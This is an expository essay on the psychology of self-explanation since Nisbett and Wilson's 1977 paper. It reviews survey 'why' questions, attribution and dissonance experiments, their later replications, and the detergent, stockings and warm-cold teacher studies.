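# Verbal reports and the causes of our judgments: the evidence since Nisbett and Wilson (1977)

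## Asking people why: survey practice and early doubts before 1977

A verbal report is what a person says, on request or while thinking aloud, about their own mental life. Some verbal reports describe a pain or an opinion, while others give reasons, as when people tell a friend why they like somebody, an employer why they want a job, or a pollster why they prefer a candidate. People give these explanations easily, and most sound sensible. For much of the twentieth century, social scientists collected them as data. Psychologists still disagree over how often the explanations are right and what people base them on. The dispute took its present form from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which the University of Michigan psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when they explain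 a judgment they are estimating what would plausibly have caused it.

Nisbett and Wilson's first page lists "why" questions that researchers had put to the public. Hazel Gaudet (1955) wrote about why people like a particular political candidate, Arthur Kornhauser and Paul Lazarsfeld (1935) about why they like a detergent, and Lazarsfeld (1931) about why they chose an occupation. The list also includes why people go to graduate school, become juvenile delinquents, marry or divorce, join a voluntary organisation, move house, seek out a psychoanalyst or fail to use a contraceptive.

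These works are surveys or guides to surveying, not experiments. (Gaudet's piece is titled *A Model for Assessing Changes in Voting Intention*, and Kornhauser and Lazarsfeld first published theirs as a paper on the techniques of market research.) Nisbett and Wilson cited them as examples of a practice that needed evidence behind it and had little, not as proof that anybody had answered wrongly. Social psychologists also routinely asked their laboratory subjects why they had behaved as they did. A few proposed to give up experiments, with the deception these involved, and simply ask people how they would think in a situation that the researcher described. How well this would work depends on how well people know their own thinking.

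Survey researchers took much of people's self-knowledge for granted. An interviewer can check a respondent's age against a birth certificate, but no such record exists for an attitude. *Asking Questions* (2023) reports that researchers usually assume respondents have immediate access to the true value of both. A "why" question also requires respondents to know what produced the attitude.

### Taking the question apart

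Lazarsfeld trained as a mathematician, and in 1925 he founded a research institute in Vienna that depended on small commissions, mostly from businesses. The socialists who worked with him wanted to understand choice in general. A Migrant Knowledge history (2020) describes them as treating voting socialist and buying soap as methodologically equivalent. Lazarsfeld came to the United States in 1933. In *The Art of Asking WHY in Marketing Research* (1935), he explained to American market researchers what he had learned from the Vienna consumer studies.

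Asking people why they did something is harder than everyday conversation makes it seem. In conversation, what matters to the person answering probably matters to the person asking. A market researcher cannot count on this, because he is looking for causes. He wants, in the words of *The art of asking why*, "all of those factors which determine the purchases" of some group of people, so a reason that merely satisfies the listener is not enough.

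Suppose an interviewer asks Clara why she ordered soup in a café. She might say that a colleague recommended it, that it was hot and cheap, or that she felt cold, and all of these could be true. *Paul F. Lazarsfeld* (Sills, 1987), a memoir by a former student, lists the three types of data that Lazarsfeld wanted from consumers: influences that lead toward the purchase (the colleague), attributes of the product (hot, cheap) and motives of the purchaser (feeling cold). An interviewer who asks a hundred customers only "why" will get an influence from one and a motive from the next, and counting the answers will not show which mattered more.

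Lazarsfeld therefore asked interviewers to specify what kind of reason they wanted and to fit their questions to each respondent's experience. For example, they need not ask a customer who lunched alone about colleagues. Lazarsfeld also warned that respondents may leave out what they take for granted. Clara may never mention that she had only twenty minutes for lunch, because it seems obvious to her.

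This grew into a procedure that sociologists call reason analysis. Kadushin's *Reason Analysis* (1968) gives the fullest account of the steps. The researcher first divides the action into phases. Going to a psychiatrist, for instance, involves realising that one has a problem, talking to friends, deciding to see a professional and picking one. For each phase, the researcher draws up an "accounting scheme", a list of everything that might have pushed the person toward the act or held him back. The interviewer first asks "why" to learn how the respondent sees the matter, then works through the scheme instead. One respondent says he buys petrol at the nearest station. The interviewer finds a nearer one on a map of the neighbourhood, asks about it, and learns that the man passes it by because it does not sell a national brand.

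At the end, somebody has to decide which factor counted most. Kadushin describes several ways to do this. The respondent can decide, a panel of judges can read the interview and decide, or the researcher can apply a fixed rule, such as ignoring party loyalty wherever another influence was present. Lazarsfeld called the crucial step "discerning", which Sills explains as establishing that a person acted because of an exposure and was not merely exposed. The work is laborious. Jeřábek (2022), in *Paul Lazarsfeld’s Methodological Innovations and Their Importance Today*, notes that interviewers generally prefer a uniform questionnaire, but here they must adjust the questions for every respondent.

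This care helps a great deal with vague questions and forgotten circumstances, but much less if the respondent never knew what influenced him.

### Contents, causes and reasons

Whether Clara could know depends on whether she is reporting content or process. Content is what a person thinks, feels or attends to. Clara felt cold, thought about the price, and noticed a photograph of the soup on the menu card. Process is the causal steps that turn a stimulus into a judgment, in her case whatever led from the card, the weather and an empty stomach to the order. She can report all the content correctly and still be wrong about which parts of it affected her order.

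A justification is a consideration in favour of a choice, whether or not it caused the choice. "Soup is good for you" justifies Clara's order even if she first thought about health when the interviewer spoke, but it would then be false as an account of what caused the order.

Introspective access is a way of knowing one's own mental processes without inferring them from behaviour or general knowledge. Suppose Clara says that the photograph influenced her, and bases this on the common knowledge that pictures sell food. She may well be correct, but a stranger at the next table could have reasoned the same way. Confabulation is sincerely giving an explanation without realising that it has no grounding in the facts it claims to report. If Clara recalls in good faith how she weighed the soup against the sandwich, but no weighing took place, she is confabulating. A customer who invents the weighing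 to impress the interviewer is lying. An explanation can be accurate without coming from introspection, so evidence about its accuracy does not settle whether it came from introspection.

Survey researchers were aware of this problem. Kadushin, whose own study of psychotherapy patients is on Nisbett and Wilson's list, conceded that people may not know their "real" reasons and that the researcher may end up with a set of rationalisations. He thought that a skilled analyst could interpret the answers, and that a person's opinion of his own main reason was worth having even if it was mistaken. He also maintained that, for simple actions, respondents who have gone through all the factors in the scheme rank them with surprising validity. He compared this to interest in an election, which he thought was best learned by asking the person. But interest is a mental content, and a voter who can report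 it accurately may still be wrong about what decided his vote.

In one of the surveys on the list, James Davis asked college graduates in the early 1960s why they were not going on to graduate school, and they mentioned lack of motivation more often than low grades. Yet their grades were lower than those of the graduates who did go on. Perhaps they were covering up poor marks by professing no interest. Kadushin replied that low grades reduce motivation and low motivation lowers grades, so only repeated interviews with the same students could show which came first. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether the students' answers were accurate. He added that the reasons people gave had agreed with group comparisons in several other studies, including Peter Rossi's survey of why families move. Such agreement gives some support for asking people their reasons, but less than it appears to, because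 the group comparisons could also be wrong about causes.

### Only the products of thought

Cognitive psychologists raised a more radical doubt. George Miller wrote in 1962 that what appears spontaneously in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Ulric Neisser said in 1967 that the processes that construct a perception never appear in consciousness, though their products do, and that the same seemed to be true of the higher mental processes. George Mandler went further in 1975, including the appraisal of situations, emotional evaluation and language production among unconscious processes.

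In Miller's example, a person asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but when asked how he arrived at it, he can usually say only that it just came to him. Perception is similar. Nisbett and Wilson remark that it would be absurd to ask somebody how much he relied on the convergence of parallel lines in judging a distance.

Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic to the claim but thought it was poorly supported. None of the three writers cited data on judgment or choice; they had extrapolated from research on perception and memory. Going from how people recall a maiden name to how they choose a career is a substantial leap, and it was not going to persuade social scientists to stop asking "why".

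They also saw that the claim did not explain why people answer at all. Asked about a maiden name, people are stumped. Asked why they dislike a neighbour, they are fluent. If they cannot observe the process that produced the dislike, the answer must come from somewhere, and anyone who denies introspective access owes an account of where. (Nisbett and Wilson's own candidate was a stock of causal theories, beliefs about what sort of thing causes what sort of response.)

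The last difficulty was that the claim left no room for correct answers. People surely explain themselves correctly some of the time, so researchers must also explain what those correct answers are based on, whether they differ in kind from mistaken ones, and when to expect each.

### How to check an explanation

To show that people explain themselves wrongly, a researcher needs to know the right explanation, which is rarely possible for a single act. If Clara ordered soup at lunch, nobody can repeat that lunch with her just as cold and hungry but without the photograph on the menu. Her sincerity doesn't show that her explanation is right, and neither does her giving the same one a week later. Occasionally the facts refute an explanation, as when she credits a photograph that wasn't on her menu. Usually, though, the factor she names was present along with many others that could have influenced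 her.

Comparing groups is more informative. Kadushin imagines a survey in which 55 per cent of those who heard a campaign speech voted for the candidate, against 45 per cent of those who did not. The speech seems to have won over ten listeners in a hundred. But people who already favour a candidate are more likely to attend his speeches, so some of the ten-point difference existed before the speech. In interviews, 10 per cent of the voters might also say they chose him only because of the speech. Kadushin stresses that this second figure has a different meaning, since it is a total of judgements about individual voters, while the first is a net difference between groups.

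Random assignment removes the trouble with the speech. Suppose the café prints two menu cards, identical except for the photograph of the soup on one, and a coin toss decides which card each of 1,000 customers gets. The photograph is the manipulated factor, which is a feature of the situation that the experimenter varies at random to measure its effect. Apart from chance differences, hunger, the weather and a taste for soup will be much the same in the two groups. Suppose 300 of the 500 customers with the photograph order soup, and 200 of the 500 without it do.

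The photograph has raised the share of soup orders from 0.40 to 0.60. Write *a* for the share of customers whom it wins over to soup and *d* for the share whom it puts off. Then *a* − *d* = 0.20, and since *d* cannot be negative, *a* is at least 0.20. So about 100 or more of the 300 soup orders in the first group would not have happened without the photograph. (With groups of this size, chance could shift the figure by thirty or so either way.)

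The interviewer then asks those 300 customers whether the photograph made the difference to their order, and 15 say yes. Even if all 15 are right, about 85 of those who said no must be wrong. Customers can also name a cause that had no effect. This happens if nearly all of them credit the low price, but orders stay the same when a second coin toss decides which of two prices each customer is offered. The price then had no effect over that range.

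The experiment tests the customers' answers as a group, so it can't show whether Clara was wrong to say no. She may be one of the 200 or so who would have had soup anyway. Even if 100 customers had said yes, matching the expected total, they might not have been the 100 who were influenced, or they might have worked out the answer from what everybody knows about pictures of food.

Experimenters can randomly assign menu cards but not marriages or careers. Some major decisions are also rare. When Kadushin reviewed the field, only 42 of 2,450 Americans in one national sample had ever been to a psychiatrist. Researchers who cared about such decisions therefore interviewed the people who had made them. Kadushin distinguished these "depth" acts, which take time and change how a person sees himself, from casual ones like buying groceries. Experiments on explanation deal mostly with casual judgments,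 and people may know their reasons for marrying better or worse than their reasons for choosing soup.

The conclusion also depends on the first comparison, because if the photograph had no effect on what people ordered, the customers who said it made no difference were right.

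## The earlier experiments the 1977 paper relied on, and how they have held up

Nisbett and Wilson took their first evidence from experiments that psychologists had run for other purposes. In most of these, an experimenter had varied some feature of a situation and measured what people did, so the comparison between groups already existed. The subjects' explanations were harder to find because few researchers had published them. Nisbett and Wilson collected them from a few printed remarks, interviews from Nisbett's own studies, and letters from colleagues.

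### Two cords and a decoy

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked each subject to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Subjects easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find another. Few found the hardest solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

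After a subject had struggled for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. The subject typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds, and Maier immediately asked where the idea came from. One subject answered, "It just dawned on me," and another, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord.

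A second hint makes it doubtful that those subjects knew what had helped them, even though they seemed to. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help people solve the problem. He showed some subjects the twirling first and the swinging cord afterwards, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had played no part. If they could observe what prompted the idea, the extra hint should not have misled them. More likely, they looked back over the last few minutes for something that resembled the solution, and a weight twirling on a cord looks a lot like a pendulum.

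Perhaps the twirling helped when combined with the swinging, even though it was useless alone. If so, the subjects were partly right, but still wrong to rule out the swinging cord. Nisbett and Wilson worried instead that Maier used only one type of problem, a spatial one, and that people may find spatial reasoning hard to put into words. That could explain reports such as "it just dawned on me", but it hardly explains why subjects credited the wrong hint.

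Everyone in Maier's experiment could see the cord move. In a 1975 experiment by W. R. Wilson (not the Wilson of the 1977 paper), listeners followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. Afterwards they could not tell these tones from new ones, yet they liked the tones they had heard better. People who don't remember hearing a tone cannot correctly say that hearing it before made them like it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that research on unnoticed stimuli was controversial and that critics had yet to respond to the newest findings. This research also has little bearing on the ordinary case, in which people noticed the cause and still did not name it.

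### Pills, shocks and a snake

Much of the remaining evidence came from research on attribution. Attribution theorists hold that people look for the causes of their own feelings and behaviour, and that the cause they settle on changes how they then feel and act.

Nisbett and Stanley Schachter tested this in 1966 with electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. They first gave some subjects a placebo pill and told them it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the symptoms people most often report when they receive shocks. Nisbett and Schachter expected these subjects to blame the pill for their symptoms and therefore tolerate stronger shocks. The pill group took four times as much current as subjects who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks.

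An interviewer then asked 12 members of the pill group why they had taken more shock than average. A typical subject said he didn't really know, but he had built radios at 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks. He said he hadn't thought about the pill because he was too worried about the shock. Only 3 of the 12 reported blaming the pill for their symptoms. When the interviewer then explained the hypothesis, subjects typically said that it was very interesting and that many people probably did reason that way, though they themselves had not.

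In 1970 Michael Storms and Nisbett tested the idea on insomniacs, who reported for two nights when they went to bed and when they fell asleep. For the next two nights, some took a placebo they believed would make them alert and speed up their heart, and others took one they believed would calm them. Storms and Nisbett predicted the reverse of the usual placebo effect, with the first group falling asleep sooner and the second group later. People who blamed the pill for their racing heart could stop worrying about what it meant, while people who were just as tense after a calming pill might conclude that their troubles were worse than they had thought.

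Subjects given the "arousing" pill reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster than before, and those given the "calming" pill took 42 per cent longer. A control group did not change. When the interviewer asked the faster sleepers why, they said that they usually slept better later in the week, that a worrying exam had gone well, or that things were improving with a girlfriend. The slower sleepers gave similar kinds of reasons. Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

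In a 1967 experiment, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed people who were afraid of snakes slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", and gave them a shock after each "shock" slide. Meanwhile the subjects heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It was actually a recording that sped up for the word "shock" but never for a snake. Afterwards these subjects went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they were just noise. Yet the two groups reported similar levels of fear of snakes.

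Researchers in the snake study asked subjects how afraid they were, not why they approached the snake, so the answers are reports of mental content rather than of causes. The study matters because psychologists had assumed that subjects consciously decide they are less afraid and then act on that decision. If so, subjects should be able to report feeling less afraid.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for every study of this kind that measured both behaviour and reported feelings. In most of them, the manipulation changed what people did without significantly changing what they said they felt. Two of the published papers gave the correlation between the two measures, and it was nil. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators, but only three still had the data, and all three found correlations close to zero. These correlations come from only a few studies, and a single rating of fear or pain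 may be too crude to pick up a modest change.

### Changing one's mind without noticing

The other large body of work was on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that clash. According to dissonance theorists, people who do something unpleasant without a good reason feel this discomfort and relieve it by deciding that the thing was not so bad. In a 1969 experiment, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked subjects to repeat a learning task with painful shocks. They told some subjects that the research was very important, and others only that the experimenter was more or less curious to see what would happen. The subjects given the weaker reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, but they did not report significantly less pain.

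Some dissonance experiments, though, do change what people say. Students who write an essay against their own opinion, believing they chose to, typically move toward the position they defended. In 1970 Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked such students what they had thought a week earlier. The students reported that they had held their new opinion all along, although their earlier answers showed otherwise.

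George Goethals and Richard Reckman produced a more dramatic version in 1973, using persuasion instead of an essay. They recorded high-school students' views on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, plus a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared counterarguments. After hearing his arguments, most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it, and those who had opposed it became much more moderate.

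Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned them that they would check their answers against the first questionnaire. Students in a control group remembered accurately. Those who had originally favoured busing recalled having, on average, opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. No student said that the discussion had changed his position.

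These students failed to remember a mental content, their old opinion, so they saw no change to explain. This differs somewhat from naming the wrong cause. But they would still badly mislead a pollster who asked why they opposed busing, because they would not mention the discussion that had changed their minds.

### Letters from colleagues, and an objection

Dissonance researchers had published almost nothing about how their subjects explained themselves. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the researchers had asked and been disappointed by the answers. They wrote to Zimbardo and Elliot Aronson, two of the field's most productive experimenters, who both confirmed this. Aronson recalled a 1959 study in which people went through an unpleasant initiation to join a group. The subjects mostly denied that the initiation had affected their attitude to the group, and they found his theory plausible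 for other subjects but not for themselves. Zimbardo remembered that when he told the subjects in his shock experiment that they had learned faster the second time, they gave replies like "I guess maybe you turned the shock down."

This evidence is informal because the letters describe typical answers from memory, without counts, and readers cannot check how the interviewers asked their questions. But both men would have been glad to hear subjects describe dissonance, so they had little motive to report falsely that subjects did not.

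Zimbardo also wrote in his letter that no subject he remembered had described anything like the process "that we knew to have occurred". But he had inferred that process from a theory, so he did not know it in the way he knew which group got which instructions. If the theory was wrong, subjects who failed to describe the process were not mistaken. The insomniacs who said they had not lain awake thinking about the pill may also have been right.

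Nisbett and Wilson replied that their doubt would still be justified even if someone showed that other processes were at work. The experimenters had varied one factor and behaviour had changed, so something about that factor must have made the difference, but the subjects did not mention it.

This is a good reply, but it concedes that the interviews no longer show that people missed a particular chain of reasoning, only that they failed to name what set it off. Several of the interview questions were also about what the subject had thought, and he can truthfully deny having thought about the pill and still be wrong to deny that it affected him. Like the test with the café's menu cards, the reply depends on the manipulated factor having had a real effect, so later attempts to repeat the experiments are important.

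### Dissonance in 39 laboratories

The largest such attempt is on induced compliance, the essay-writing method that Bem and McConnell used. For Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants. The model was a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and an implausibly large effect. (It came after the 1977 paper, so this is a test of the method and not of a study that Nisbett and Wilson cited.)

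In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. The experimenter told one group to write arguments for the rise. A second group agreed to write the same kind of arguments after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for a committee to examine. Dissonance theorists would expect the second group to favour higher fees most afterwards, because those students could not tell themselves that somebody had made them argue for the rise.

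The reminder made students feel freer to decline. On a nine-point scale of that freedom, the second group averaged 6.50 and the first 4.44. But it had no detectable effect on their opinions. On another nine-point scale, agreement with the fee rise averaged 2.60 among those who had chosen to write, 2.66 among those who had not, and 2.14 in the third group. Most students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier, and since then the groups had moved by 1.00, 0.97 and 0.47 points respectively.

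Writing the arguments affected students' attitudes a little, but freedom to refuse apparently did not. It is unclear why the writing had an effect. Students who argued for the rise felt more conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had chosen to write, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to the rise, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Perhaps some students were persuaded by their own arguments. Most laboratories worked under pandemic precautions such as masks, but several had found the classic effect before, and Vaidis and colleagues saw no significant variation in the effects between sites.

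A student in this experiment might say that her freedom to refuse had nothing to do with her opinion of the fees. On these figures she would probably be right, though a psychologist who trusted the older studies would have counted her answer as a failure of self-knowledge. If she said that writing the arguments had no effect on her opinion, she might be wrong. But writing them made an average difference of only about half a point (1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53), so many students' opinions may not have changed. Vaidis and colleagues did not repeat the initiation or the shocks that Aronson and Zimbardo described in their letters, and those effects could still be real.

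### Sleeping pills and false heartbeats

Two later studies did not reproduce the result of the insomnia experiment. Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, repeated it with 42 insomniacs and what they considered a more accurate measure of sleep. Their equivalent of the original "arousal" group showed an ordinary placebo reaction instead of falling asleep faster. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, tested 48 more insomniacs and also found that the pills had the effect the instructions suggested. Both reports appeared before the 1977 paper, but its account of the insomnia experiment mentions neither.

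If subjects in the original experiment fell asleep faster only by a fluke, the students who credited a finished exam or a patched-up romance may have been right. But in both later experiments the description of the pill seems to have affected sleep in the opposite direction, so a subject who said that it made no difference could still have been mistaken.

Wilson later acknowledged the problem in *Improving the academic performance of college freshmen* (Wilson and Linville, 1982), which said that the insomnia study had been "embroiled in controversy" over how far it generalised, and that few experiments of its kind had succeeded. The Mind Hacks blog post *Reverse psychology in a pill* (2009) mentions a 1983 study that found the effect again, but only in insomniacs who obsessively monitored themselves. If that finding is right, other insomniacs could correctly deny the effect.

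Studies of false heart-rate feedback have also had mixed results. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* repeated Valins and Ray's conditions and added an untreated group and a group led to believe that snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. In *Boundary conditions of false heart-rate feedback effects on avoidance behavior*, Borkovec and Glasgow tested 48 women who were afraid of snakes and found the original effect only among those who had not taken a behavioural test beforehand, which could reconcile the results. Perhaps women who had just seen how they behaved near a snake relied less on the heart-rate feedback.

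Valins had also played false heartbeats to men looking at photographs of seminude women, and the men responded most strongly when the heartbeat sped up. The review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* covers two replications. One found the same order for all three kinds of heartbeat, and the other found at least the same kind in first place. In a newer experiment, *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, a false pulse on the wrist had no average effect on how people rated emotional faces, though an effect emerged with longer exposure. False feedback about the body can probably sway judgments, but not reliably enough to assume that it did so in a particular group of subjects.

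### Bystanders who denied the crowd

By 1970, Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown in many experiments, in a wide variety of settings, that people are less likely to help somebody in distress when more witnesses are present. In one, subjects overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, and the more people who could hear it, the less likely any one of them was to rush to help.

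Latané and Darley asked their subjects whether the other people had influenced them, and tried putting the question "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly". The subjects persistently said no. Like the café customers who would have ordered soup anyway, some of them were surely right, but if company reduces helping, others were wrong. (People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that company would make no difference.)

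The bystander studies come closer than the pill studies to what Nisbett and Wilson needed, because the effect had been found repeatedly and the question was whether something had influenced the subjects, not whether a theory of their thought processes was right. But Nisbett and Wilson saw another explanation for the subjects' denials. Someone who has just failed to help a stranger having a seizure has a strong motive not to admit, even to himself, that something as trivial as other people's presence was the reason.

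## Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments: detergents, stockings, a teacher and a novel

Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies on matters that few people have a motive to lie about, such as why a brand of detergent came to mind or which pair of stockings was best. They chose everyday kinds of judgment and used little deception. Nearly all the features they varied were verbal, so that subjects would not leave one out merely because it was hard to put into words. They also made sure that subjects knew what they had seen or read and how they had responded, so that a failure to name a cause could not be explained simply by a failure to notice it.

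The procedure was much like the café example with its two menu cards. Nisbett and Wilson reported that subjects' answers about what had influenced them were almost never right. Subjects typically denied the influence of features that had changed their responses and credited features that had made no difference.

### Ocean, moon and Tide

Two people sometimes start humming the same tune at the same moment, and neither can say why. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that something around them had set off the same associations in both. To study this, they had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then do a word-association task. They expected the pair "ocean-moon", for example, to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs meant to prompt a particular answer raised the share of students who gave it, on average from 10 to 20 per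 cent.

Immediately afterwards, the students explained each of their answers. Nearly all could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said the words had probably had an effect.

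A third sounds low, but even perfectly accurate students would not all have said yes. If a word pair doubles the number of "Tide" answers, half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. To work out how many should have said yes, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ students whom the word pair influenced

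Nobody can observe the second number directly, so Nisbett and Wilson estimated it by taking the number of target answers from students who had learned the pair and subtracting the number from students who had not.

Suppose 100 students learn "ocean-moon" and 100 do not. In the first group 20 say "Tide", and in the second 10 do, so the word pair produced about 10 of the first group's 20 answers. If 15 students in the first group report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 15 ÷ 10, or 150 per cent, and at least 5 of the 15 are probably wrong. The real ratios varied by target word from 0 per cent, where nobody reported an influence, to 244 per cent, where many more students reported one than the word pair had probably affected.

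As with the café customers, even a ratio of exactly 100 per cent would not show that the students who reported an influence were the ones who had been influenced. If 10 students reported an influence, all 10 could be among those who would have said "Tide" anyway, or they could have said yes because they reasoned that one word often brings another to mind.

The ratio is also very sensitive to chance, because its denominator is a small difference between two small counts. Suppose about 40 students had learned a given pair and 40 had not. The average effect would then be 8 target answers against 4, which implies that the pair influenced about 4 students, but chance could easily make that estimate 1 or 7. If four students reported an influence, the ratio would be 400 per cent with an estimate of 1 and 57 per cent with an estimate of 7. Some of the spread from 0 to 244 per cent may therefore be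 noise. The ratios of zero are harder to explain this way, because if a word pair influenced several students and they knew it, at least one of them should have said so.

Students did not report greater influence from the word pairs that had greater effects. Across the eight pairs, the reported effects had a slight negative correlation with the real ones, but with so few pairs, chance could hide a moderate positive relationship.

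Eugene Borgida, Nisbett and Amos Tversky made a similar comparison in an unpublished study. They asked 60 students to guess how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in each of three experiments. Some of the 60 first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved, and some of those also watched a short videotaped interview with him. Psychologists call such a starting value an anchor if it pulls later estimates towards itself. The researchers had expected the video to strengthen the pull, but found only weak support for this. The anchor's effect did vary between experiments. In some cases the students' estimates bunched closely around the participant's behaviour, while in others they were, if anything, more scattered than the estimates of students who knew nothing about him.

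The students reported relying on him moderately in every case. Their answers may have been about right on average, but they didn't show when the anchor had mattered. This is a more serious failure than a single wrong answer, because students who could observe the influence should have reported more of it when it was stronger.

### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident. They had been trying, without success, to vary the smell of garments on display. Under the guise of a consumer survey in shops, they asked 378 passers-by which of four different nightgowns was of the best quality, and asked another 52 which of four pairs of nylon stockings was. The four pairs were identical, though the shoppers did not know this. In both studies people favoured garments further to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often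 as the leftmost.

When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everybody said no. Most gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman.

Since the stockings were identical, the ratio of far-right to far-left choices gives a rough idea of how many of these denials were wrong. About four times as many shoppers chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. If that ratio is accurate, nearly three-quarters of those who chose the far-right pair would not have chosen it had it been on the far left. But there were only 52 shoppers, so at most about ten chose the far-left pair, and a few more choosing it would have lowered the ratio considerably.

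Nisbett and Wilson did not know why position mattered. They suggested that shoppers were following their habit of looking around before buying, and so held off from choosing the garments they saw first. If so, shoppers favored the right-hand pair because they saw it last rather than because it was on the right.

Studies have not generally found a preference for the last item. Dayan (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, surveyed studies in which people saw all the options at once, and most of these studies had found a preference for the middle. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists findings of a middle preference for items including highlighter pens, chairs, chewing gum, faces and paintings. Dayan knew of only three exceptions, one of which was the stocking experiment. In the second, an analysis of real elections, candidates won more votes when their names came first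 on the ballot. In the third, people choosing between equally long routes preferred to make their first turn as late as possible.

Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012), in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, showed people rows of five pictures and found that they preferred the one in the centre. The researchers then offered them real socks, which according to Coglode's *Centre-Stage Effect* were identical white pairs, arranged vertically. Live Science reports that most people chose the middle pair, and that the two lowest positions were the least popular. The vertical display could not test for a preference for the right, but if people look from top to bottom, an advantage for the last item seen should have made the lowest pairs popular. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose among four pairs, so there was no single middle one, but a preference for the centre would have led them to the two inner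 pairs, not to the one on the far right.

In his own experiments on menus, Dayan gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu, with the same dishes in different orders, and promised one of them the meal he or she picked. A dish got 56 per cent of its orders when it was near the beginning or end of its category and 44 per cent when it was near the middle. A Tel Aviv café then alternated two menus over 30 days, and the split across 951 real orders was almost the same, at 55 and 45 per cent. Dayan had no satisfying explanation for why menus differ from most other displays. The review *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* also describes seemingly inconsistent results, with bottles in the middle of supermarket shelves proving popular but candidates doing best when listed first on ballots.

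Position influences choices, but the direction varies by setting and the effect is often modest. When the effect is as small as it was in Tel Aviv, most people who deny that position influenced them could be right. If a drink gets 45 orders from the middle of the list and 55 from the end, its position may have caused only 10 of the 55.

None of this proves that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were uninfluenced, since a preference can be real in one shop and absent in another. If it was a fluke, though, the people who gave the interviewer a worried glance were right. A shopper who said that her pair had a better knit or weave would still have been wrong about the stockings, because all four pairs were the same. (Later writers have disagreed about what such answers were meant to explain.)

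### A warm teacher and a cold one

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a person influences judgments of that person's particular qualities. In its weak form, people who like someone assume that the qualities they know little about are good. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) looked for a stronger form, in which liking someone changes how people judge qualities they can see and hear for themselves.

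Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute videotaped interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a pronounced French accent. Half saw him play a likeable teacher who enjoyed discussion and respected his students. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly. In this version he said he allowed little discussion, because there was "a time to be a student and a time to be a professor", and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading.

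The students liked the warm teacher much more, giving him an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, against 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was about evenly divided on his accent, but the cold group overwhelmingly found it irritating.

The teacher might have smiled more when he was playing the warm role. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This is a sensible control, but it doesn't rule out a harsher accent or tone of voice in the cold role.

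The experimenters then asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the teacher had affected how they rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. Those who reported an effect were equally likely to say it had raised or lowered their ratings, whichever version they had seen. Most stuck to their denials in conversation afterwards, and some got heated. One woman said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance", and added that she had kept to it. Her account may have been accurate, but the students as a group were wrong about whether their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings.

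Another 56 students answered the reverse question, whether the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said, on balance, that all three had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had reversed cause and effect. His looks and accent were the same in both interviews, so they could not have caused one group to like him so much less than the other.

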